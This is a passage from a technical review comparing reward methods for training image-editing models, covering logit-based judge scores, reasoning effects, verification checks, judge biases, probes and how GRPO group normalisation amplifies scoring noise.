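| Sampled score after reasoning | 62.37% | 121 |
| Sampled score | 60.82% | 118 |

The paper does not state how many pairs the test contained, but all six percentages match multiples of 1/194 to two decimal places, which suggests about 194 pairs. That number would fit a design with one pair for each of the 200 inputs, of which the team discarded six. A multiple of 194 would also fit, but then all six counts would have to share a common factor by coincidence.

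If there were 194 pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is a little over 3 percentage points. The 0-to-5 logit score was right on 27 more pairs than the sampled score, a difference that chance would be unlikely to produce. It was right on 15 more pairs than the Yes/No logits, but this lead is less certain. Because both methods judged the same pairs, the uncertainty in the lead depends on how many pairs only one of them got right. If there were 40 such pairs, the lead is about 2.4 standard errors, but if there were 80, it is only about 1.7.

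Li and colleagues also report that the logit score did best across different kinds of edit. With nine types of task and 194 pairs, each type would have only about 20 pairs and a standard error near 10 points, so a breakdown by task is weak evidence.

The treatment of ties could change the comparison considerably. The paper counts a pair as correct if the image with the higher reward is the one people preferred. Taken literally, this rule makes a tie between two sampled scores an error. For images A and B, a sampled score would be correct 42% of the time under this rule, but would earn 62% if a tie were worth half a point, as in the tests on text. If 40 of the 194 pairs had tied sampled scores, giving half a point for each would raise the sampled score's accuracy from 60.8% to 71.1% and remove most of the logit score's 14-point lead.

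Logit scores have the opposite problem with pairs that people marked as equivalent. They almost never give two images exactly the same reward, so they would fail on nearly every such pair if the team kept those pairs in the test. The team doesn't report how it handled them. Guo and colleagues avoided the issue by removing equivalent pairs from their tests.

Ties can't explain the lead over the Yes/No logits, since neither readout produces many of them. They also can't explain why the logit score did worse after reasoning. Another weakness of the comparison between sampled and logit scores is that the two methods may have used slightly different prompts, since the paper describes the sampled ratings as running from 1 to 5 and the logit ratings from 0 to 5.

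In a second part of the study, the annotators gave each edit a score from 1 to 5 and a label of "Good", "Bad" or "Indistinguishable". Li and colleagues report that the distribution of logit scores was the closest to that of the human scores and separated good edits from bad ones more clearly than the other methods. Similar distributions are weaker evidence than pairwise accuracy, because a method could match the human distribution while giving high scores to the wrong edits.

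Ties lose information for training, however a test counts them. If a sampled score gives all 12 versions of the red car a 4, the group gives the editor no training signal. The logit score would rank the 12, which helps only if the ranking is better than chance. The results on text suggest that it is, since the mean was right on about 70% of tied pairs.

### Why reasoning can weaken a logit score

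In Li and colleagues' human study, reasoning lowered the accuracy of the logit score by 11 percentage points but raised that of the sampled score by 1.5, or three pairs out of 194. With reasoning, the logit score was correct on only two more pairs than the sampled score. Reasoning therefore removed nearly all of the logit score's advantage, but the study does not show that reasoning makes judges worse in general.

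Part of the explanation is mathematical. Because a logit score read after a reasoning text $R$ depends on that text, the variance of a written rating splits into two terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_R\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid R)\big]}_{\text{draw of the rating}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_R\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid R]\big)}_{\text{choice of reasoning text}}$$

Reading the logits removes only the first term, the variance from drawing the final digit. In the earlier example, the judge mentions the repainted house in half of its attempts. Suppose its expected rating is 1.2 when it mentions the house and 4.2 when it doesn't. Both are 1.5 away from the average of 2.7, which gives a variance of 2.25. If drawing the final digit adds another 0.4, reading the logits removes 0.4 out of 2.65, or 15%. A judge that answers immediately might spread its probabilities over both low and high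 ratings and give a score near 2.7 every time.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the judge's score distributions narrow with reasoning, as this account predicts. With ratings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distributions on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.101 and 0.060. They interpret this as the result of the judge following one line of reasoning, which removes its initial uncertainty.

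When the judges gave scores and the program took the mean, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. For answers rated alone on RewardBench, it raised accuracy across the four judges by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode. Almost all of the gain came from the small models, and GPT-4o improved by only 0.6 points. As in Li and colleagues' result, reasoning did the most damage to the readout that depends on the spread of the probabilities.

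Reasoning was more useful when a small judge had to name the better of two answers instead of scoring them. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%, which is worse than guessing. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two texts directly demands more of a model, so the reasoning helps more than the lost spread hurts. An editing judge gives a score, but it also has to compare two pictures, the original and the edit, so we can't predict from the results on text whether reasoning should help it.

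Li and colleagues explain the problem differently, comparing it to exposure bias. Language models learn from text written by people but have to continue their own text, so an early mistake affects everything after it. In their account, the judge similarly attends more to its written justification than to small details in the pictures. For example, a judge that has written "the car is now fully red" may give a high rating even though one door is still blue.

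The two explanations lead to different predictions about the average score over many reasoning texts. The average should recover what a single text loses if each text merely commits the judge to one of several views, but it will be just as wrong as a single score if reasoning pushes the judge in the same wrong direction each time. Li and colleagues did not test this, but a 2026 experiment did.

### Short reasoning with a check

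Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing*, worked on edits that combine several pictures, such as putting a watch from one photograph on a runner in another. The judge has to check that the watch and the scene match the original photographs and that a person could wear a watch that way. They accept that long reasoning can lead a judge away from what the picture shows, but argue that a judge can't work out such relations if it has to answer with a digit straight away.

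Their reward, called EVR, uses a multimodal model twice and does not fine-tune it, so it is also training-free. In most of their experiments the model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. The procedure for one edited image is as follows:

1. Separate prompts ask about five aspects: whether the object matches its reference, whether the scene matches its reference, whether the two fit together, whether the edit follows the instruction, and how good the picture looks.
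2. For each aspect, the model writes five short assessments independently, each with a reason and a rating from 1 to 5.
3. A second prompt shows the model the pictures together with the five reasons and asks which of them the pictures support. It accepts or rejects each one.
4. The program averages the ratings whose reasons passed the check. If none passed, it averages all five.
5. It takes the geometric mean of the five aspect scores and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

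With $v_{d,i} = 1$ for an accepted reason and 0 for a rejected one, the score for aspect $d$ and the combined reward before rescaling are, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

$$r_d = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} v_{d,i} S_{d,i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} v_{d,i}}, \qquad R = \Big(\prod_{d=1}^{5} r_d\Big)^{1/5}$$

The geometric mean makes it harder for high scores to compensate for a failure in one aspect. An edit that scores 5 on four aspects and 1 on a fifth gets 3.6 instead of the 4.2 that an ordinary average would give.

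The second prompt relies on the idea that checking a specific claim is easier than assessing a picture from scratch. In one example, the watch face is turned sideways so that the runner could not read it. Direct ratings, the average over several reasoning texts and the logit score were all between 4.4 and 5. One of the five assessments mentioned the problem. The check rejected those that praised the edit, and the final score was 3. Miao and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it provides little evidence of how often the check works.

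Their comparison with human judgement is more informative. They adapted Edit-R1's logit score to their five aspects and set it beside other ways of using the judge:

| Method | Alignment with human judgement |
|---|---|
| All aspects in one answer, with reasoning | 0.473 |
| Each aspect separately, written rating, no reasoning | 0.578 |
| Each aspect separately, one reasoning text | 0.629 |
| Each aspect separately, logit score | 0.643 |
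| Each aspect separately, average over five reasoning texts | 0.659 |
| EVR | 0.707 |

The paper doesn't give a formula for this alignment or the number of human judgements behind it, so small differences in the table may be noise. Still, the logit score did clearly better than the written rating without reasoning and slightly better than a single reasoning text. This supports Edit-R1's scoring method on a task it was not designed for. Reasoning improved the written rating more than it did in Li and colleagues' study. Miao and colleagues do not report logit scores read after reasoning, which did badly in that study.

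Averaging over five texts did better than using one, as the first explanation predicts. It also reduced the variance of the rewards from 0.074 to 0.064. Averaging five independent draws removes four fifths of the variance that comes from the draws, so the drop of 0.010 implies that the draws contribute about 0.0125, or a sixth of the total for a single text. This rough estimate includes the variance from sampling both the reasoning and the final rating. The other five sixths come from differences between images that averaging does not remove, whether they reflect quality or a fixed error of the judge.

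There is also evidence for the second explanation. On 500 generated samples, a single assessment had a 70% chance of being valid and supported by the picture. If failures were independent, at least one of five assessments would be valid in 99.8% of cases, but the actual figure was 89%. On difficult edits, the judge tended to repeat the same mistake, and averaging can't correct a mistake that appears in every assessment. Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right.

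Training results also favor EVR, but by a smaller margin. Miao and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit with each reward and had a larger model, Qwen3.5-plus, score the results. The overall score rose from 0.56 to 0.65 with the logit reward and to 0.68 with EVR from the 8-billion-parameter judge. They conclude that the logit reward does poorly on aspects that require deduction, but their results support only a mild version of this claim. The score for how well object and scene fit together, the aspect that depends most on common sense, rose from 2.22 before training to 2.54 with the logit reward and 2.63 with EVR. The gap was wider for whether the object matched its reference (4.02 against 4.36), which depends largely on careful looking.

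The length of the reasoning also affected the results. In another set of training runs, the editor scored 0.66 before training, 0.79 after training with EVR, 0.75 with a version that used no reasoning, and 0.74 with a version whose assessments came from a model that reasons at length. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct produced both these scores and the training rewards, so the scores may partly reflect how well the editor had learned to make edits that this model rates highly.

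EVR requires far more computation than a logit score. Each image needs 25 written assessments and five checks, while Edit-R1 needs a single pass. Miao and colleagues report that the extra waiting time was negligible because the judge worked in parallel with the editor's training, but this does not reduce the amount of computation.

### The other Edit-R1: a trained verifier

In the Edit-R1 framework of Guo and colleagues, the trained judge starts with a list of about ten questions written for the picture and instruction. Three or four cover whether the edit follows the instruction, three or four cover whether the rest of the picture has stayed the same, and two or three cover image quality. For "change the car to red", the list might include "Are all the doors red?" and "Has the house kept its colour?" The judge answers each question with 0 or 1, explains its answers and then writes a score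 from 0 to 10. A program reads this score from the text and does not use the logits.

Training the judge took two stages. In the first, several models wrote reasoning and scores for candidate edits, and another, ByteDance's Seed-1.5-VL, checked their answers to the individual questions. The judge then learned to imitate the reasoning with the most correct answers.

The second stage used the human preference pairs. For each pair, the judge writes several reasoning texts and scores for the edit that people preferred, and as many for the other edit. A text about the preferred edit earns a reward equal to the share of the other edit's scores that it beats:

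$$r_j^{w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{\tau_j^{w} > \tau_k^{l}\}$$

Here $\tau_j^{w}$ is the $j$-th score of the preferred edit, $\tau_k^{l}$ is the $k$-th score of the other edit, and $N$ is the number of texts for each. The reward for a text about the other edit is the fraction of the preferred edit's scores that are higher than the score that text led to. Suppose the preferred edit gets scores of 8 and 6, and the other gets 7 and 5. The text that led to the 8 gets a reward of 1, because 8 is higher than both 7 and 5, and the text that led to the 6 gets 0.5, because 6 is higher than only the 5. The update makes texts like the first more likely and texts like the second less likely. A tie adds nothing to the reward, so this stage also trains the judge to avoid giving both edits the same score.

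Guo and colleagues measured accuracy on their own set of human preferences:

| Judge | Reasoning only | Questions only | Both | Both, after the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.5-VL, not trained for this task | 72.2% | – | 79.3% | – |
| Seed-1.6-VL, not trained for this task | 71.2% | 69.4% | 77.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained | 64.1% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained | 68.9% | 70.9% | 75.4% | 82.2% |

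The paper labels the second column "Verify" and describes it in one place as using explicit questions and in another as filtering training data. Only the first meaning can apply to the two models that had no training. When Seed-1.6-VL had a list of questions to answer, reasoning added nearly 8 points, which is evidence against a general rule that judges should not reason first. The result also suggests that the kind of reasoning matters, since a judge with a list of questions returns to the picture for each point, while a judge writing a free analysis can drift away from it.

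The test did not include a logit score, so it does not show whether reasoning with questions beats Edit-R1's direct readout. The 82.2% can't be compared with Li and colleagues' 74.74% either, because the two teams used different images, different editors and different rules for equivalent pairs. On EditReward-Bench, a public test, the trained judge reached 78.2%. Luo and colleagues' reward model, EditScore, reached 65.9% at the same size, or 72.7% with extra computation for each score.

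A more accurate judge did not always produce a better editor. Guo and colleagues used several of these judges to train FLUX.1 Kontext and measured the results on GEdit-Bench, where GPT-4.1 rates the edits. The editor scored 5.77 before training. Training with the first-stage version of the 3-billion-parameter judge lowered the score to 5.63, while training with the second-stage version raised it to 6.10. The first-stage and second-stage versions of the larger judge raised it to 6.20 and 6.24. Seed-1.5-VL raised it to only 6.03, although it had been more accurate than the first-stage version of the larger judge. The editor trained with Seed-1.5-VL followed instructions better than before training, but the visual quality of its pictures dropped from 7.25 to 6.44.

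One combination remains untested in all of these experiments. A program could have the judge write $K$ independent reasoning texts, read the expected rating after each, and average the results:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}[S \mid R_j]$$

This would remove the noise from drawing the final digit and reduce the variance from sampling the reasoning text by a factor of $K$. It would not correct mistakes that the judge repeats in every text. With $K = 5$, it would also require five written reasoning texts per image, while Edit-R1 needs none.

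## Errors that remain in a logit score

A score read from the logits still contains the judge's own errors. An error's effect on training depends on whether the judge makes it for every edit in the group or only for some.

### Biases that cancel and biases that stay

The score of edit $i$ in a group can be written as a sum:

$$s_i = q_i + b + c + d_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the rating that careful people would give, $b$ is a bias in every score the judge gives, $c$ is a bias tied to this picture and instruction, and $d_i$ is a bias tied to this one edit. Subtracting the group's mean leaves

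$$s_i - \bar{s} = (q_i - \bar{q}) + (d_i - \bar{d})$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the terms $b$ and $c$ because they are the same for the whole group. A judge that scores every edit half a point too high therefore trains the editor as well as an accurate one, provided that the scores don't cluster at the top of the scale. The bias $d_i$ remains because it varies between edits. If six of twelve equally good edits have a shinier car and the judge adds 0.1 for the shine, those six end up 0.05 above the mean and the others 0.05 below it, so the update favours shinier cars.

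A constant bias can still do harm when scores are not being compared with each other. For example, the filter in *UniWorld-V2* checks a group's mean score against a fixed threshold, so a judge that scores too high puts more groups above it.

Kumar and colleagues measured the biases of three multimodal judges: LLaVA-Critic-7B, an open model built for evaluation; Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, an open general model; and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges rated 5,717 written answers to questions about images, and one person had rated each answer from 1 to 5. Because the judges rated written answers rather than edited images, the results only suggest how a judge of edits might behave. LLaVA-Critic overrated answers about AI-generated pictures from one dataset by 1.23 points on average, but answers about ordinary photographs from another by only 0.04. Group comparison would remove such a difference, since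 all edits in a group start from the same picture.

All three judges also squeezed their scores towards the middle. The averages below follow from the biases that Kumar and colleagues report.

| Judge | Average score where the person gave 1 | Average score where the person gave 5 | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 2.73 | 4.26 | +0.38 |
| Phi-4 | 2.98 | 3.96 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.89 | 4.13 | −0.05 |

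Phi-4 has almost no overall bias, yet its scores for the worst and best answers differ by only one point on average. Some narrowing of this range is unavoidable, because an error on an answer that deserves a 1 can only raise its score. The narrowing doesn't change the order of the average scores, but it shrinks the real differences between them, so a given $d_i$ can more easily reverse the order of two edits.

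### Changes to the prompt

A logit score is repeatable only for one exact prompt. When Kumar and colleagues removed the request for a written analysis from LLaVA-Critic's prompt, its correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.402 to 0.380. The share of scores with more than 99% of the probability on one rating doubled, from 25.6% to 51.4%. (Reasoning had the opposite effect on the text judges that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested, whose distributions it narrowed.)

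The rating scale matters too. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tried five scales in *JudgeMoE*, from 1–3 up to 1–100, on 30 combinations of text judge and dataset, and each scale was the best in at least one. Choosing the scale and readout separately for each combination worked better than always using 1–5 or 1–10, but that choice requires some human-scored outputs.

Rewording the prompt does no harm within a group if it raises every score equally, but it does if it changes their order. The chat template that nearly halved Qwen3-VL's correlation in the TOPReward tests changed the order. Developers can check for this with a small test, scoring a few hundred groups with two versions of the prompt and counting the pairs whose order reverses. This measures how stable the order is, but both prompts can still produce the same wrong order.

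### Nearly all the probability on one rating

If "4" has a probability of at least 0.99 on Edit-R1's scale, the expected rating is between 3.96, with the remaining 0.01 on "0", and 4.01, with it on "5". After rescaling, the score is between 0.792 and 0.802, so twelve edits that the judge rates this way are almost tied.

Such peaks were common in the tests by Kumar and colleagues:

| Judge | Top probability above 0.99 | Top probability above 0.999 | Exact agreement with the person |
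|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 25.6% | 6.6% | 32.2% |
| Phi-4 | 43.0% | 16.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.0% | 77.4% | 32.1% |

At most 39% of the ratings Gemini gave with a probability above 0.99 could have matched the person's, even if all of its agreements were among them. Kumar and colleagues call this overconfidence. But the probability measures how likely the judge is to write that digit next, not how likely a person is to agree. These judges wrote an analysis first, which often settles the digit before they write it. The person's rating is also uncertain, since nobody else checked it.

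The small probabilities can still differ a good deal. Suppose two edits both get 99.59% on "4". The first has 0.4% on "5" and 0.01% on "3", and the second has these two reversed. For the first edit, "5" is 40 times as likely as "3", but the expected ratings are almost the same, at 4.004 and 3.996. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 3 before the softmax would widen this gap from 0.008 to 0.19. This needs no training, but it would enlarge meaningless differences as well as real ones.

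### Prediction intervals for a judge's scores

Kumar and colleagues used conformal prediction to find out how far a judge's score can be from the human rating. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Set aside some items with known human ratings, here half of the 5,717.
2. Fit a rule that predicts the human rating from the log-probabilities of the five score tokens, and record how far each prediction is from the truth.
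3. Find the distance $\hat{q}$ that is large enough for 90% of these errors.
4. For a new item with the prediction $\hat{y}$, report the interval from $\hat{y} - \hat{q}$ to $\hat{y} + \hat{q}$.

If the new items resemble the old ones, the interval contains the human rating at least 90% of the time. The method doesn't assume that the judge's probabilities are accurate or that its errors follow a bell curve. The version that Kumar and colleagues preferred uses a small neural network to predict a distribution of human ratings for each item, so the intervals can be narrower for some items than for others.

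The guarantee holds only on average. LLaVA-Critic's intervals contained the human rating 90% of the time overall, but only 53% when that rating was 1. Rounding the ends of the intervals to whole ratings raised the 53% to 89% and made the intervals wider.

The intervals averaged 3.05 points wide for LLaVA-Critic, 3.13 for Phi-4 and 2.85 for Gemini, on a scale that spans 4 points. Human raters gave 11% of the answers a rating of 1, so an interval from 2 to 5 for every item would contain the human rating 89% of the time. That interval is 3 points wide and requires no judge. By this standard, the probabilities from LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4 gave the method almost no information about the absolute rating, and Gemini's gave a little.

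Gemini had the most peaked probabilities of the judges, yet its intervals were the narrowest. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the information in the small probabilities. The method uses the logarithms of the probabilities, so it can distinguish a runner-up next to the top rating from one far away. An expected rating uses much less of this information because it weights each rating by its probability. Gemini's ratings also had the highest correlation with human ratings (0.459), which may account for part of the result.

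Part of the intervals' width comes from the human ratings. On Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions that several people had scored, LLaVA-Critic's intervals were only 0.68 points wide. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the task and the quality of the annotations matter more than the judge. But Phi-4's intervals on a sample of the same captions were 3.60 points wide, which contradicts this conclusion.

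### Ranking without reliable scores

The width of LLaVA-Critic's intervals varied widely between datasets, and it was a poor guide to how well the judge ranked the answers:

| Dataset | Content | Interval width | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AesBench | Aesthetic quality | 2.08 | 0.402 |
| WIT | Images from Wikipedia | 2.38 | 0.164 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 3.08 | 0.507 |
| DiffusionDB | AI-generated images | 3.41 | 0.089 |
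| InfographicsVQA | Infographics | 3.50 | 0.411 |

On charts, the judge was bad at giving the right score but ranked answers better than on any other dataset. On WIT the pattern was reversed, perhaps because the human ratings there varied little and were easy to enclose in a narrow interval.

For group-based training, ranking matters more than the absolute level of the scores, because subtracting the group mean removes that level. Wide intervals are therefore no reason to reject a judge as a reward. However, a good correlation across a dataset doesn't show that the judge can rank edits within a group. Twelve attempts at the same edit usually differ less in quality than twelve random items, which lowers the correlation. If a judge has a correlation of 0.5 across a dataset and quality varies half as much within a group, the correlation within the group drops to about 0.28, assuming errors of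 the same size. Errors tied to the picture and instruction cancel within a group, which raises the correlation. If these make up half of the error variance, the correlation within the group is about 0.38.

Only a test on edits of the same picture can settle this. Edit-R1's human study was such a test, and its result is better evidence about the reward than any of these correlations.

### More specific prompts

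The easiest remedy is to tell the judge what to look for. Edit-R1 does this with task-specific requirements, which take some writing but need no labels and very little extra computation.

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CheckDistill*, made the requirements specific to each instruction. Their team at Alibaba had Gemini 3.0 Flash write a checklist from the original picture and the instruction, before it saw any edits. The checklist resembles the list of questions that Guo and colleagues' verifier answers. Cai and colleagues then tested an untrained Qwen3.5-9B on MMRB2, a benchmark of human preferences:

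| In the prompt | What the judge wrote | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Scores only | 55.76% |
| Checklist | Scores only | 58.90% |
| Nothing extra | Reasoning and scores | 61.07% |
| Checklist | Answers to the checklist and scores | 63.41% |
| Checklist with answers | Scores only | 70.60% |

The checklist alone added about 3 points. This is a modest gain, since the reported accuracies suggest a test of roughly 1,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 70.60% result required more than a better prompt. Another model, presumably Gemini, had already compared the pictures and answered each question, so Qwen only had to turn the answers into scores.

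Writing a checklist takes one extra model call per instruction, or 24 calls for a training round with 288 edits. Answering the checklist separately for each edit requires far more calls, but the reward is still training-free.

### Pooling several judges

Averaging over judges removes only the errors that they don't share. If $m$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average's error is

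$$\sigma^2 \left( \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m} \right)$$

The six text judges in *JudgeMoE*, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, had an average error correlation of 0.78. For their average score, the formula gives an error variance of about $0.81\,\sigma^2$, so averaging reduces the typical error by only 10%. Adding more judges like these could not raise the reduction above 12%.

*JudgeMoE* therefore gives the judges different weights for each item. A small network receives their score distributions and assigns judge $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$. The program combines the probabilities $p_k^{(j)}$ of each rating $k$ into

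$$q_k \propto \exp\left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_j \alpha_j \log p_k^{(j)} \right)$$

with $T = 0.7$, and takes the expected rating under $q$. This is a weighted geometric mean, which favours ratings that all judges find plausible. It also gives an overconfident judge something close to a veto. With $T = 1$ and two equally weighted judges, a rating with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001 gets a combined value of only 0.007 before rescaling.

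Across ten combinations of dataset and scale, the average rank correlation with human scores was 0.383 for *JudgeMoE*, 0.304 for equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge. The last figure is biased upward because Liu and colleagues picked the best judge for each combination after seeing the results. Even so, *JudgeMoE*'s lead over the best single judge in these ten combinations could still be due to chance. With six more combinations included, the lead averaged 0.039 and *JudgeMoE* was ahead in 12 of 16. This is stronger evidence, although several combinations share the same data.

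Equal weighting, the only one of these pools that needs no human scores, did worse than the best single judge. Kumar and colleagues found something similar with images, where combining the log-probabilities of all three judges gave wider intervals (3.14 points) than using Gemini alone (2.85). Averaging over prompts can also hurt, at least for text, since adding copies of the same models with different prompts made *JudgeMoE* worse.

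Six judges would have to score 1,728 images per round instead of 288. The combined reward is also no longer training-free, because the network that weights the judges learns from human scores, even though each judge's own parameters stay fixed.

### One score per criterion

A single rating leaves the judge to decide how much a repainted house counts against a perfectly red car. Separate ratings move this decision into a formula. Cai and colleagues use four, each from 0 to 9: whether the edit follows the instruction ($S_{IF}$), whether other attributes of the edited object are unchanged ($S_{AP}$), whether the rest of the picture is unchanged ($S_{CP}$), and how good the picture looks ($S_{PQ}$). The reward is

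$$R = \left(0.4\,S_{IF} + 0.35\,S_{AP} + 0.25\,S_{CP}\right)^{0.8} \cdot S_{PQ}^{\,0.2}$$

The formula can also introduce errors. An editor that returns the original picture unchanged should get 0 for following the instruction, but it could get 9 for everything else. Its reward would be $5.4^{0.8} \times 9^{0.2}$, or about 6.0. An attempt that recolours most of the car but also part of the street, with ratings of 6, 6, 4 and 7, would get 5.8. Copying the input is a known weakness of image editors, and this formula could reward it whenever the other attempts in the group are poor.

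Choosing the weights by hand, rather than fitting them to human preferences, keeps the reward training-free. Rating several aspects can take little extra computation. Cai and colleagues' scorer gives all four ratings in an answer of about ten tokens, whereas EVR uses a separate prompt for each of its five aspects.

### Reading the hidden state

Before a language model computes its logits, it has a long vector of numbers at the current position, called the hidden state. The logit of each token is roughly the product of this vector $h$ and a fixed vector for that token, so the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are

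$$z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}} = (w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$$

The vectors $w_{\text{Yes}}$ and $w_{\text{No}}$ come from general training on text, and nobody chose them for rating edits. A probe replaces their difference with a new vector $w$ and a constant $a$, learned from labelled examples:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + a)}}$$

The judge doesn't change. The probe can also use the hidden state of an earlier layer, which may contain information that never reaches the logits.

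*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two readouts on text. The judges decided whether an answer to a science question met a given criterion, and GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts. Performance was measured by macro-F1, the average of the accuracy-like F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A judge that always gives the same verdict cannot exceed 0.5 on this measure.

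| Qwen3 judge | Written verdict | Yes/No logits | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| 4 billion | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The smallest judge's hidden state clearly contained information that its logits did not capture well. But the comparison exaggerates what a probe would add to a group-based reward. A logit verdict counted as "met" whenever "Yes" was more likely than "No", while Xie and colleagues tuned the probe's threshold on separate data. A judge biased towards "Yes" would do badly in this test even if it ranked the answers well. The probe's advantage also shrinks as the judge gets larger, and Edit-R1's largest judge has 32 billion parameters.

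Labels for a probe are cheap. A probe trained on 100 questions reached 0.805, and the one that Xie and colleagues used as a reward needed 3,766 verdicts from GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. Training with that probe raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643. Written verdicts from the 8-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594 and took almost 11 times as much judging time. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with the Yes/No logits, so the experiment doesn't show that a probe is a better reward than a logit score. The 8-billion-parameter probe was more accurate on fixed answers but raised the policy's score to only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suspect that it gave too many answers nearly the maximum score, which left little difference between the scores within a group.

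A probe may also become less accurate when its inputs change. On answers from two other language models, the 1.7-billion-parameter probe's macro-F1 fell to 0.741, still well above the logits' 0.424. Gulati and Wunder trained probes on the internal activations of their mathematics judges. When people could review only the lowest-scoring 5% of answers, the probes caught a larger share of the errors than the Yes/No probability did in all six tests, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. Every probe did worse on the other set of problems, although numerical precision and answer length also changed. The images an editor produces change as it trains, so a probe that scores them might need new labels during training.

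A reward that uses a probe is not training-free, however small the probe is, because the probe learns from labels. The reward also inherits the preferences of the labeler, in this case GPT-4o.

### CheckDistill: training the scorer itself

Cai and colleagues gave up training-free scoring but kept the logit readout. They collected about 40,000 edits, half from an existing dataset and half from Qwen-Image-Edit. Gemini 3.0 Flash wrote checklists, answered them for each edit and gave the four ratings. People compared pairs of edits, and the team discarded edits whose ratings contradicted the human comparisons.

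The first round of training taught the model to give the four ratings, both directly and after working through a checklist. In the second round, the same model acted as teacher and student. The teacher received the checklist, the answers and the reasons, while the student received only the instruction and the two pictures. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities, with more weight on ratings where the teacher's expected score was close to Gemini's. Basing this weight on the teacher's most likely rating instead lowered accuracy on MMRB2 from 72.3% to 70.6%, so the expected score also helped train the judge. The finished scorer needs no checklist. For each criterion, a program computes the expected rating from the probabilities of "0" to "9".

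| Scorer | MMRB2 | MER-Bench | EditReward-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 62.4% | 47.2% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, untrained | 65.3% | 57.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained with GRPO | 69.7% | 56.3% | 81.1% |
| CheckDistill, from Qwen3.5-9B | 72.3% | 56.7% | 82.9% |

Most of the improvement came simply from training on this task, since ordinary GRPO achieved much of it. If the two teams ran EditReward-Bench in the same way, the untrained model already matched the 78.2% scored by the 7-billion-parameter verifier that Guo and colleagues trained. As general models improve, training a scorer may therefore add less on some tests, though the gap on MMRB2 is still 10 points.

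Cai and colleagues also used the scorer to train Qwen-Image-Edit with DiffusionNFT. Its score on ImgEdit-Bench, where a language model rates edits from 1 to 5, rose from 4.29 to 4.46. Cai and colleagues report 4.30 for the Qwen editor that Li and colleagues trained with Edit-R1, but *UniWorld-V2* reports 4.48 for its Qwen editor on the same benchmark. The trained scorer appears to be the much better reward only against the lower figure. The two projects also started from different versions of Qwen-Image-Edit and used different training data. A fair comparison would train the same editor twice on the same data, once with each reward.

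## How group normalisation amplifies noise

A judge's errors affect the editor only through the training update, which rescales them. Subtracting the group's mean score removes any error shared by all edits in the group. Dividing by a standard deviation then stretches or shrinks the remaining differences, by an amount that depends on which scores are used to compute that deviation.

### Division by the group's own deviation

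In GRPO, the number that decides how strongly an output counts in the update is called its advantage. For output $i$ in a group of $G$ outputs with scores $s_1$ to $s_G$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} s_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(s_j - \bar{s})^2}$$

Suppose an editor makes four attempts at each of two instructions. "Change the car to red" is easy, and all four attempts succeed. "Remove the car" is harder because the editor has to fill in the street behind it, and the results range from poor to good.

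| Instruction | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the car to red | 0.96, 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Remove the car | 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.212 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

The score gaps among the removals are 30 times as large as those among the red cars, yet the advantages are identical. Multiplying every score in a group by the same positive number does not change the advantages, and their squares average to 1. Every group therefore has the same total weight in the update, however close its scores are.

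The only exception is a group whose scores are all exactly equal. Programs usually add a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage in such a group is 0. Ties like this are common with written ratings but almost never happen with the finer logit scores, so groups like the red cars still affect the update when logits are used.

To see what this does to noise, let the real differences in quality within a group have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the scoring noise one of $\nu$. If the two are independent, the share of the variance that comes from noise is

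$$\frac{\nu^2}{\tau^2 + \nu^2}$$

When the scoring noise has standard deviation $\nu = 0.01$, it accounts for 0.25% of the score variance in a group whose true scores have standard deviation $\tau = 0.2$, and 80% in a group with $\tau = 0.005$. After normalisation, both groups count equally in the update.

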